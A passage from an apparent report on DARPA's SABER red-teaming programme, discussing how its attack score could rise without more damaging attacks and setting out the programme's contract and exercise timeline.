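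DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% between the first and last experiment of each exercise, but a team could meet that target without finding a more damaging attack. With equal weights, the computed pattern in the table would reach it if its time and cost both fell by about 43%, even if the vehicle slowed down no more than before. Readers of any future results will need to see P separately to tell whether an attack does more damage.

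No SABER results appear to have been published by early December 2026. DARPA had expected to start in November 2025, but BAE Systems received its contract only in February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), a US software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the programme's 24 months began in February, the first exercise should run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the second from March to November 2027. Participants need DARPA's approval to publish, so the lack of published results does not indicate whether the attacks have worked.
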